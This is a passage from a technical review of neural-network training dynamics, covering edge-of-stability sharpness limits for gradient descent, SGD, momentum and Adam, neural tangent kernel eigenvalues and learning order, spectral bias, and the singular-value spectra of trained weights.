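Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Let $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ be the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let $\gamma = \|\nabla S\|^2$. Then

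$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\gamma}{2}x_t^2\right).$$

These two equations produce a cycle:

1. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once it passes $2/\eta$, $y$ is positive, and $x$ changes sign at every step while growing in size.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\gamma$, the third-order term outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
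4. Below $2/\eta$ the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness can rise again.

Cohen and colleagues later described the average path through these oscillations with a differential equation, the central flow. If the oscillation along $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging the gradient over it gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S.$$

For the sharpness to stay at $2/\eta$, the variance must be $\sigma^2 = 2\alpha/\gamma$. The extra drift is then $-(\alpha/\gamma)\nabla S$, which exactly cancels the part of the descent direction that would raise the sharpness. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the drift in this form. The equation predicts the size of the oscillation and that the loss falls smoothly along the average path. The measured loss is higher than the loss on that path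 by about $\sigma^2/\eta$.

### What forces the curvature up to the limit

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ once it is there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why it gets there at all. Let $d_k$ be the $k$-th step of gradient descent, and let $r_k$ be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The change in loss is exactly

$$L(w_{k+1}) - L(w_k) = -\frac{\|d_k\|^2}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - r_k\right).$$

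Adding up $K$ steps gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|d_k\|^2\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - r_k\right) = 2\left(L(w_0) - L(w_K)\right).$$

The right side is at most twice the amount by which the loss can fall. So if the sum of squared step lengths, $E_K$, keeps growing, the curvature cannot stay far below $2/\eta$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a loss that can fall by at most 2, the curvature must be at least 160 at some step by the time $E_K$ reaches 0.1, and at least 196 at some step by the time it reaches 1.

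The proof assumes a loss that is bounded below and has continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks unless one smooths them. The more important condition is that $E_K$ keeps growing. When steps are very small, each one lowers the loss by about $\|d_k\|^2/\eta$, so at $\eta = 0.01$ a total fall of 2 corresponds to $E_K = 0.02$. The guaranteed curvature is then $200 - 200 = 0$, so the result gives no useful guarantee. Litman presents the result as a force toward $2/\eta$ from arbitrary starting points, but it applies only to runs whose steps remain large enough for $E_K$ to keep growing. It also does not establish how long the curvature stays near the limit.

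Some training runs never reach the edge of stability. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with learning rates spanning seven orders of magnitude. The sharpness fell below its initial value at the lowest rates and rose without reaching the edge at intermediate rates. It settled at a level inversely proportional to the learning rate only at the highest rates. In the first two regimes, optimisers with different kinds of momentum gave almost identical sharpness curves once their learning rates were adjusted for the total weight that momentum gives to past gradients. Progressive sharpening thus seems to depend on the network and the data, while the optimiser determines where it stops.

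At the edge of stability, the sharpness can settle noticeably above $2/\eta$. *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured the ratio of sharpness to its theoretical limit for a five-layer network. For plain full-batch gradient descent, the median ratio rose from 0.90 at the lowest of five learning rates to 1.62 at the highest. For AdaGrad, which scales each parameter's step by its accumulated past gradients, the median reached 21. An update need not point along the sharpest direction, so the curvature along it can be much lower than the sharpness.

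Lee and Lee therefore propose using the curvature along the actual update. For plain gradient descent, their measure equals Litman's $r_k$ divided by $2/\eta$. Its median stays at or below about 1 for all the optimisers, which is partly a result of the definition, because the measure is below 1 exactly when a step along a descent direction lowers the loss.

### Small batches, momentum and Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and its sharpness settles below $2/\eta$. Liao and colleagues explain the gap by adding noise to the equation for $x$. If the noise along $u$ has variance $\sigma_u^2$, each step adds $\eta^2\sigma_u^2$ to the average of $x^2$. For the sharpness to stay constant, that average must still equal $2\alpha/\gamma$. The factor $1+\eta y$ must therefore be slightly below 1 to absorb the added variance, which gives

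$$y = -\frac{\eta\,\gamma\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 208 with the full batch and 191 with batches of 50, while a convolutional network settled at 202 and 131. The formula implies that the gap is inversely proportional to the batch size, and the measured exponent was −1.27 instead of −1. This supports the mechanism, but they tested only how the gap scales, because its predicted absolute size is sensitive to errors in measuring $\alpha$.

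Another quantity does settle near $2/\eta$ under plain SGD. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

$$\mathbb{E}_B\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\, g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\right],$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch $B$. It is the average curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient.

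Momentum replaces the gradient in the update with a running sum of gradients, in which each gradient's weight shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ at every step. For a gradient $g$ that flips sign at every step, the sum is $g(1-\beta+\beta^2-\dots) = g/(1+\beta)$. This damps the oscillation along sharp directions and raises the limit to $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. For a steady gradient, the sum is $g/(1-\beta)$, so the effective learning rate is higher. According to the analysis of Andreyev and colleagues, this effective rate determines stability when noise dominates. In their experiments, batch sharpness settled near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones, with a broad transition in between.

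They checked that these plateaus were real stability limits by changing the settings partway through training. With small batches, raising the learning rate or momentum made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the new limit. The experiments covered only fairly simple image classifiers trained with squared error, and no one has yet proved that batch sharpness controls stability when momentum is present.

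Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}$. Adam's momentum is a weighted average instead of a sum, so the limit is larger by a further factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. The table gives the limits for a learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.9$.

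| Training method | Quantity that settles at the limit | Limit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | Sharpness | $2/\eta$ | 200 |
| SGD without momentum | Batch sharpness | $2/\eta$ | 200 |
| SGD with momentum, small batches | Batch sharpness | $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ | 20 |
| SGD with momentum, large batches | Batch sharpness | $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ | 380 |
| Full-batch Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | $\frac{2(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)\eta}$ | 3,800 |

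### Language-model pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from small image networks. Cai and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in language models of 43 to 787 million parameters, which they trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. At more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, they compared real training with training on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

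Under the quadratic approximation, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is too high for a large positive curvature. It also diverges at any learning rate if the curvature is negative, because the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ then exceeds 1. With $\lambda = -5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the displacement grows 11-fold in 50 steps, and halving the learning rate doubles the time this takes. Real training doesn't diverge this way, since the true loss cannot fall below zero and the curvature must change along the path. Cai and colleagues use the term "edge of convexity" for checkpoints where the lowest eigenvalue is negative but at most a tenth the size of the highest.

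Measuring the lowest eigenvalue is harder than measuring the highest. The Lanczos algorithm on a single batch mostly finds negative curvature peculiar to that batch. Across ten batches at one checkpoint, the top eigenvectors were similar but the bottom ones were almost perpendicular to one another. Cai and colleagues therefore drew a new batch for every multiplication:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta_p\left(A_B + \mu I\right)v.$$

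Here $A_B$ is the preconditioned Hessian of the batch (plus a constant for weight decay), $\eta_p$ is a small step size and $\mu$ is a trial shift. If $\mu$ is too small to cancel the negative curvature of the average Hessian, $v$ eventually grows without limit. A search over $\mu$ finds the value at which $v$ stops growing, and the lowest eigenvalue is minus that value.

One test for the edge of stability adds a quadratic penalty to an approximation of the loss, just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature. It then simulates 25 to 50 steps of AdamW on the corrected approximation at a range of learning rates around the one used in training, with the same batches each time. A checkpoint counts as being at the edge if the lowest rate that makes the simulation diverge is within 10% of the rate used in training. Simulating avoids computing the exact stability limit, which depends on both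 the average Hessian and how the Hessian varies between batches.

In a sweep of the three larger models, 54 of 90 checkpoints at the three lowest peak learning rates were at the edge of stability, and 79 of 90 met the criterion for the edge of convexity. The paper's abstract says the edge of convexity is "always observed", which overstates these results. However, a checkpoint can fail the criterion because its negative curvature is too large, so the quadratic approximation doesn't necessarily work at the 11 checkpoints that failed.

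The edge of stability depends on the training settings:

- **Learning rate decay.** In runs of the 43-million-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.002, an abrupt cut to 60% of the peak or less ended the edge of stability for the rest of the run. After a cut to 70% from a higher peak of 0.008, it returned at 26 of 36 checkpoints.
- **Batch size.** The same model stayed at the edge for most of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, it left the edge early and did not return.
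- **High learning rates.** At peak rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 checkpoints of the larger models were at the edge. At most of the others, the real learning rate was well above the estimated limit.

For the 787-million-parameter model, the learning rate exceeded the estimated limit at 44 of 50 checkpoints with peak rates of 0.0025 or more. But 0.0025 was the best peak rate for that model, so exceeding the estimated limit is not always harmful.

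The method's theoretical guarantee covers only an idealised version that averages over batches, whereas the experiments ran one simulation per learning rate. Cai and colleagues also used a small vocabulary and removed sequences containing rare tokens, because Adam's rescaling can inflate the curvature of parameters that rarely receive a gradient. In models with ordinary vocabularies, the top eigenvalue may therefore mostly reflect rare tokens. The tested models also normalised queries and keys, which limits overly large attention scores, another cause of instability.

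### Growth that eigenvalues miss

All these limits concern the eigenvalues of the matrix that multiplies the error at each step. When that matrix is symmetric, as $I-\eta H$ is, every error shrinks at every step if the eigenvalues are all below 1 in absolute value. When it is non-normal, meaning that it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, an error can grow before it shrinks. For example, dividing the matrix $W$ from the first section by 6 gives eigenvalues of 0.83 and 0.5 but a spectral norm of 1.12. Multiplying by $W/6$ repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero, but a single multiplication can lengthen a vector by 12%.

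Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, points out that momentum and Adam both have non-normal update matrices. For momentum on a single parameter $\theta$ with curvature $\lambda$, the matrix acts on the pair of $\theta$ and the running gradient sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-\eta\lambda & -\eta\beta \\ \lambda & \beta \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.162 \\ 5 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } \eta = 0.18,\ \beta = 0.9,\ \lambda = 5.$$

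Both eigenvalues have size 0.95, but the matrix can lengthen a vector about fivefold in one step. Much of this growth depends on the choice of units. Multiplying the gradient sum by $\eta$, to give it the same units as $\theta$, reduces the largest growth from 5.1 to 1.4. If the sum starts at zero, $\theta$ never moves further from the minimum than its starting point. Similarly, if Adam's scaling matrix $P$ is held fixed and momentum is left out, multiplying each parameter by the square root of its entry in $P$ makes the update matrix symmetric. Temporary growth is then limited to the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest entries of $P$, although that ratio can be large.

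In the main test, Ghosh trained a 241-parameter network with momentum and counted nine loss spikes in the first 95 steps. The condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which limits temporary growth, was mostly 50 to 500 during this period and 10 to 30 afterwards. The largest eigenvalue stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout. The test shows that the condition number can distinguish calm from unstable periods, but not that it detects growth when all the eigenvalues are below 1, because that never happened.

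Sharpness gave earlier warning of the spikes, by 23 to 85 steps, while the condition number gave no warning of the first two. However, Ghosh used a sharpness threshold of $2/\eta = 11.1$. The limit with this much momentum is $2(1+\beta)/\eta = 21.1$, and using it could shorten the warning.

### Sharpness and generalisation

A long-standing hypothesis holds that flat minima, those with low sharpness, generalise better. The best-known evidence comes from Keskar and colleagues, who found in 2017 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy than training with small ones. This does not show that flatness caused the better accuracy, since batch size also changes the noise in training. Comparisons between learning rates have a similar problem, because the learning rate largely determines the sharpness at the edge of stability. A correlation between sharpness and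 test accuracy may therefore only reflect an effect of the learning rate.

A more basic objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the same function can have almost any sharpness. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Take a network with a single neuron and loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At any minimum, where $w_1w_2=1$, the Hessian is

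$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The sharpness is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, although both points give the same predictions on all data. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

The objection doesn't affect the stability limit. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10,0.1)$, where the largest eigenvalue exceeds the limit of 20. Sharpness could still be informative about the solutions that a particular training method finds. There are also measures that rescaling doesn't change. For example, multiplying each second derivative by the two weights involved gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points. Such a measure answers the objection, but whether it predicts test accuracy has to be tested empirically.

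Kwag and colleagues studied which examples benefit from training at the edge of stability. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks, and when it reached the edge they split the run in two. One copy continued unchanged, while the other used half the learning rate and so left the edge for a time. Staying at the edge sped up learning on images artificially shifted far from their class average and on images with deliberately wrong labels. It slowed learning on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes.

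The groups that benefited had gradients that aligned with the top eigenvector and stayed large. Shifting the unusual images in random directions, instead of all in the same one, largely removed their advantage. With cross-entropy loss, where gradients shrink once the network is confident, only the mislabelled images benefited. Fitting wrong labels faster is unlikely to help generalisation, so the limit on sharpness is not always beneficial. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew, so it is uncertain how much it matters for language models, which choose among thousands of tokens.

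## Kernel eigenvalues and the order in which a network learns

The eigenvalues that limit the learning rate also determine how quickly a network learns different patterns in its training labels. Let $f$ be the vector of the network's outputs on the training examples, $y$ the vector of labels and $\frac{1}{2}\|f-y\|^2$ the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the parameters at the rate $-J_\theta^\top(f-y)$. The outputs change at $J_\theta$ times that rate, so

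$$\frac{df}{dt} = -J_\theta J_\theta^\top (f-y) = -K(f-y),$$

where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. If $K$ stays constant, the solution is

$$f_t - y = e^{-Kt}(f_0 - y).$$

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern across the training examples, and the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The error falls to $1/e$ (about 37%) of its initial size by time 0.1 when $\lambda = 10$ and by time 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 10 and 1,000 steps.

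Under squared loss, $K$ shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the Gauss–Newton matrix $J_\theta^\top J_\theta$, because multiplying an eigenvector of $K$ by $J_\theta^\top$ gives an eigenvector of that matrix with the same eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, therefore sets both the speed of the fastest-learned pattern and the step limit $2/\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_1 = 10$, the learning rate must stay below 0.2, so the error along a pattern with $\lambda = 0.1$ shrinks by less than 2% per step. The ratio of a pattern's eigenvalue to $\lambda_1$ thus limits how fast the network can learn it, which is why *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* includes the conditioning of the NTK in its combined index.

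Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that $K$ stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. As a network gets wider, each neuron's activation changes less during training, but the combined effect on the output does not shrink. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, they found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is nearly constant across the digits, so such a network learns the average label about 40 times as fast as the next pattern.

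They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial outputs only along the second pattern. The wider the network, the more closely its path matched the predicted exponential. The narrower networks converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how much the kernel changed in networks with three hidden layers, and found the change roughly inversely proportional to width.

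### How label errors reach the predictions

Rearranging the solution gives the outputs as a mixture of the labels and the initial outputs:

$$f_t = (I - e^{-Kt})\,y + e^{-Kt} f_0.$$

Changing the labels by $\delta$, with the same initial weights, therefore changes the outputs on the training examples by

$$\Delta f_t = (I - e^{-Kt})\,\delta = \sum_i \left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)(v_i^\top \delta)\, v_i.$$

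The table gives the factor $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, the share of a label change that has reached the outputs.

| Eigenvalue | Time 0.1 | Time 1 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Early stopping can filter out label noise because random errors are spread over all the patterns. If 1,000 labels have independent errors of equal variance, about 1% of the total squared error lies along the ten patterns the network learns fastest. If the true labels lie mostly along those ten, training can stop when the network has learned nearly all of the signal and little of the noise.

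A short calculation shows how much of each pattern the network should learn. Suppose that the outputs start at zero, the true labels have a component $s$ along some pattern, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ there. After learning a share $a$ of the pattern, the expected squared error relative to the true labels is $(1-a)^2s^2 + a^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

$$a = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

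The ideal share is 90% for a pattern whose signal is three times as large as the noise, and 10% for one whose signal is a third as large as the noise. A single stopping time can at best approximate these shares, and only if the patterns with large eigenvalues are also those with a strong signal.

For a new input $x$, Lee and colleagues' solution gives the change in the prediction as

$$\Delta f_t(x) = \sum_i \frac{1-e^{-\lambda_i t}}{\lambda_i}\,(k_x^\top v_i)(v_i^\top \delta),$$

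where $k_x$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training examples. The fraction never exceeds $t$, however small the eigenvalue. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it is about 10 at time 10, but approaches 1,000 if training continues indefinitely. Stopping early thus limits how strongly errors along the slowest patterns can affect new predictions, although the overlap $k_x^\top v_i$ also tends to be small for those patterns.

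Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a related result for a particular data model in which a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. Gradient descent at first fits only the correct labels, and the weights must move far from their initial values before the network fits the wrong ones. But if the errors are systematic, as when annotators consistently confuse two classes, they may lie along a pattern the network learns quickly, in which case early stopping will not remove them.

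### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. The NTK explanation is easiest to follow for inputs spread evenly around a circle. As *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* explains, the kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so multiplying by it is a convolution. Convolving a sine wave with such a kernel returns a sine wave of the same frequency, so the sine waves are its eigenvectors.

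The eigenvalues fall as frequency rises. *A Generalized Weighted Optimization Method for Computational Learning and Inversion* (2022) quotes a theorem that, for two-layer networks with inputs on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the eigenvalues eventually fall as $k^{-n}$ for even frequencies $k$. On a circle ($n=2$), a wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn. With ten-dimensional inputs, doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by about 1,000.

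In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers added noise to the training labels as a wave of adjustable frequency and measured the error against clean labels. Low-frequency noise worsened the best validation score. High-frequency noise hardly affected it, because the validation loss reached its minimum early in training, before the network fitted the noise. In a follow-up with noise concentrated in the high-frequency patterns of a different kernel, validation loss was lowest at about step 200, when the outputs matched the clean labels most closely. These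 experiments support the account of early stopping for high-frequency noise, but they also show that early stopping does not keep the network from fitting low-frequency noise.

Spectral bias also occurs in larger image classifiers. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs measured it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021). On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. It therefore matters where a function is smooth, and a smoother function is not always better. Which patterns are easy to learn also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a complicated curved surface within the input space.

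### Deep linear networks

A network without nonlinearities can represent only linear functions, but its weights do not learn at constant exponential rates. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for such a network with two weight matrices, $W_2W_1$. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and took the SVD of the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs:

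$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each piece, or mode, links one input direction to one output direction with strength $s_k$. Suppose the initial weights are aligned with these modes. For a mode of strength $s$, let $a$ be the weight from its input direction into the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from there to its output direction. Then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

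where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate and $t$ now counts passes through the data. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, their product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Starting from $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at $t = 1.04\tau$, by which time a mode of strength 1 has reached only 0.8% of its final size. The weaker mode is half learned at $3.45\tau$. The network therefore learns the modes one after another in order of strength, with long plateaus between rapid improvements. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network learns only the strongest ones.

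The NTK explains the plateaus. The error $s-u$ shrinks at the rate $2u/\tau$, so $2u$ acts as the kernel eigenvalue. It equals $a^2+b^2$, consistent with the rule that a two-layer linear network's kernel eigenvalues are sums of squared singular values. For the mode of strength 4, the eigenvalue grows from 0.002 to 8 during training. Learning is therefore slow until the eigenvalue has grown, whereas with a fixed kernel the error would fall fastest at the start.

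Saxe and colleagues found that the solution also closely matched simulations from small random weights, where the modes do compete. They also compared it with a tanh network trained on data generated from a branching tree, in which broad distinctions correspond to stronger modes than fine ones. The curves were similar, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

This behaviour requires small initial weights. If they are large, $a^2+b^2$ is already large, and the network can fit the data with little relative change in its kernel. Researchers call training with a nearly fixed kernel "lazy" and training in which the kernel changes substantially "rich". *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact solutions for deep linear networks across both regimes.

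### When the kernel changes during training

If the kernel is fixed, changes inside the network during training do not affect how it learns. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the fixed-kernel theory therefore cannot capture the essence of deep learning. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, and measurements show that much of what these networks learn depends on that change.

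Most of the kernel's change can happen early in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the NTK of a vision transformer on ten training examples for 800 epochs (passes through the training data). The kernel's distance from its eventual form fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the matrix looked almost the same from epoch 219 onward. The paper presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly. But if the kernel changes a lot before it settles, its later stability does not justify predictions made from the initial kernel. Ten examples can also reveal only a small part of the kernel's spectrum.

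Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined what the kernel learns. A two-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 29 first fitted its training examples, then suddenly began to answer unseen ones correctly, a transition known as grokking. Its solution uses waves in the two numbers and in their sum and difference. After training, the NTK had two distinct groups of 56 large eigenvalues:

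- **The first group** matched waves in each number separately. It did so even before training, because of the architecture and the way the data encode the numbers.
- **The second group** matched waves in the sum and difference. Its overlap with the sum waves was small at first, rose fastest around the start of grokking, and reached 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

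A match between kernel eigenvectors and useful patterns is therefore evidence of learning only if it was absent at initialisation.

Lin also compared the NTK with principal component analysis of the activations in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. For 13 of 14 grammatical properties, such as whether the predicted word is a plural noun, the best NTK eigenvector identified the property more accurately than the best principal component. The NTK may have had an advantage because it contains derivatives of the model's outputs, and the properties describe the word the model predicts. The results are also only correlational, since Lin did not test whether intervening on these patterns changes the model's behaviour.

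The learning rate affects how far the kernel turns toward the labels. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this with

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|y\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The measure reaches 1 when the label vector is the only pattern the kernel can learn. They trained a fully connected network and a vision transformer on about 2,000 images from two classes, starting from the same weights and stopping at about the same loss. Higher learning rates led to greater alignment.

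Most of the increase in alignment came at the edge of stability, in phases when sharpness was falling. In the fully connected network, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step in those phases. When sharpness was rising, its average change was between −0.001 and 0.0003. Adding a sharpness penalty to a smooth version of gradient descent also increased alignment, which suggests that falling sharpness contributes to the change in the kernel. Jiang and colleagues proved such an effect for a two-layer linear network under simplifying assumptions.

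The most direct test of how much the change matters is to freeze the kernel partway through training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a 20-layer residual network on small photographs for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation in the parameters and continued training. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from freezing it at initialisation. Freezing it after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. In the first few epochs, ordinary training beat the linear approximation even at very low learning rates, so large steps do not fully explain the early gap.

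The fixed-kernel picture may suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because a pretrained network starts with a kernel it has already learned. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the NTK of a pretrained transformer stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes only that the relative interactions in the kernel stay roughly stable, and cites supporting experiments with short fine-tuning runs. Longer runs, or tasks that require a model to learn very different patterns, could still change the kernel substantially.

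## What the singular values of trained weights show

At initialisation, the singular values of a weight matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and training moves some of them away from it. Researchers can check for these departures using only the weights, even when a published model's training data are secret. They have used the results to judge how well a layer is trained and decide which parts of a matrix they can delete.

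### From a random bulk to outliers and heavy tails

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described six stages that a layer's spectrum can pass through during training, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) lists them in order. The spectrum first looks random. A few values then move past the edge of the bulk and become distinct outliers. Later the bulk itself decays and the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed, which means that the number of eigenvalues of a given size falls only as a power of that size. In the last stage, rank collapse, the layer loses most of its information.

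How far a matrix's singular values depart from the random law depends on the matrix's role and position in the network. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter language model Pythia. In block 20, the value matrix $W_V$ developed strong outliers late in training, while the attention-output matrix $W_O$ stayed close to the random law. Block 2, nearer the input, had fewer and smaller outliers.

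Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculated when an outlier appears in a simple case. A linear "student" matrix $W$ learns to copy a fixed rank-one "teacher" matrix $uv^\top$ from unlimited random data. Each step of gradient descent moves the student a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the teacher, so after $t$ steps

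$$W_t = (1-\eta)^t\, W_0 + \left[1-(1-\eta)^t\right] uv^\top.$$

The random part shrinks while the signal grows. An outlier appears once the signal exceeds $r^{1/4}$ times the scale of the remaining noise, where $r$ is the ratio of rows to columns. If the initial weights have scale $\sigma_W$, this happens at

$$t_c = \frac{\ln\left(1+r^{1/4}\sigma_W\right)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}.$$

With $r=0.5$, $\sigma_W=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the crossing occurs between the fifth and sixth steps. At that point the student has learned 46% of the teacher, although its largest singular value still looks random.

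For nonlinear networks, Park and colleagues calculated only the first step and relied on simulations for the rest. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) solved a related model with noise and with inputs that vary more in some directions than others. In some cases, the outlier emerges and later returns to the bulk as the model overfits.

Neither calculation derives heavy tails, but Park and colleagues sketch how they might arise, in an argument they call "purely schematic". Near a minimum, noise from small batches spreads the weights along each Hessian eigenvector with a variance proportional to $1/h^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. Many nearly flat directions could then produce a power law.

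*From SGD to Spectra* starts from the noise instead. It models SGD as gradient descent plus random noise of equal strength $D$ in every direction, and derives an equation for each singular value. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \ge n$, the noise changes $\sigma_k$ at an average rate of

$$\eta D\left[\frac{m-n}{\sigma_k} + \sum_{j\neq k}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_k-\sigma_j}+\frac{1}{\sigma_k+\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

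The term $1/(\sigma_k-\sigma_j)$ makes singular values repel one another, more strongly the closer they are. This report corrects the coefficients in the paper's formula, which halves the repulsion and has a different first term. For a one-column matrix, whose singular value is the length of that column, the paper's formula gives $m/(2\sigma)$, but the correct value is $(m-1)/\sigma$.

Repulsion explains why noise spreads the spectrum out, but noise alone produces only a random bulk. To model the spectrum at the end of training, the paper replaces the interactions with an average restoring force and fits the resulting curve to the data. The curve is a gamma distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially rather than as a power law, as the paper claims, so it cannot explain a heavy tail. The experiments are consistent with this. Forecasts for the eight largest singular values of a small network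 began to drift at about batch 300, as the tail developed, and the fitted curve predicted too few large values.

### The tail exponent alpha

Martin and Mahoney's theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, holds that training builds up correlations in the weights that help a network generalise, even without an explicit penalty on complexity. Its main measure is the exponent $\alpha$ of a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$, fitted to the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ above a cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$. If $n$ eigenvalues exceed the cut-off, the standard estimate is

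$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. At $\alpha=2$, 10% of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times the cut-off, compared with 0.1% at $\alpha=4$ and 0.001% at $\alpha=6$.

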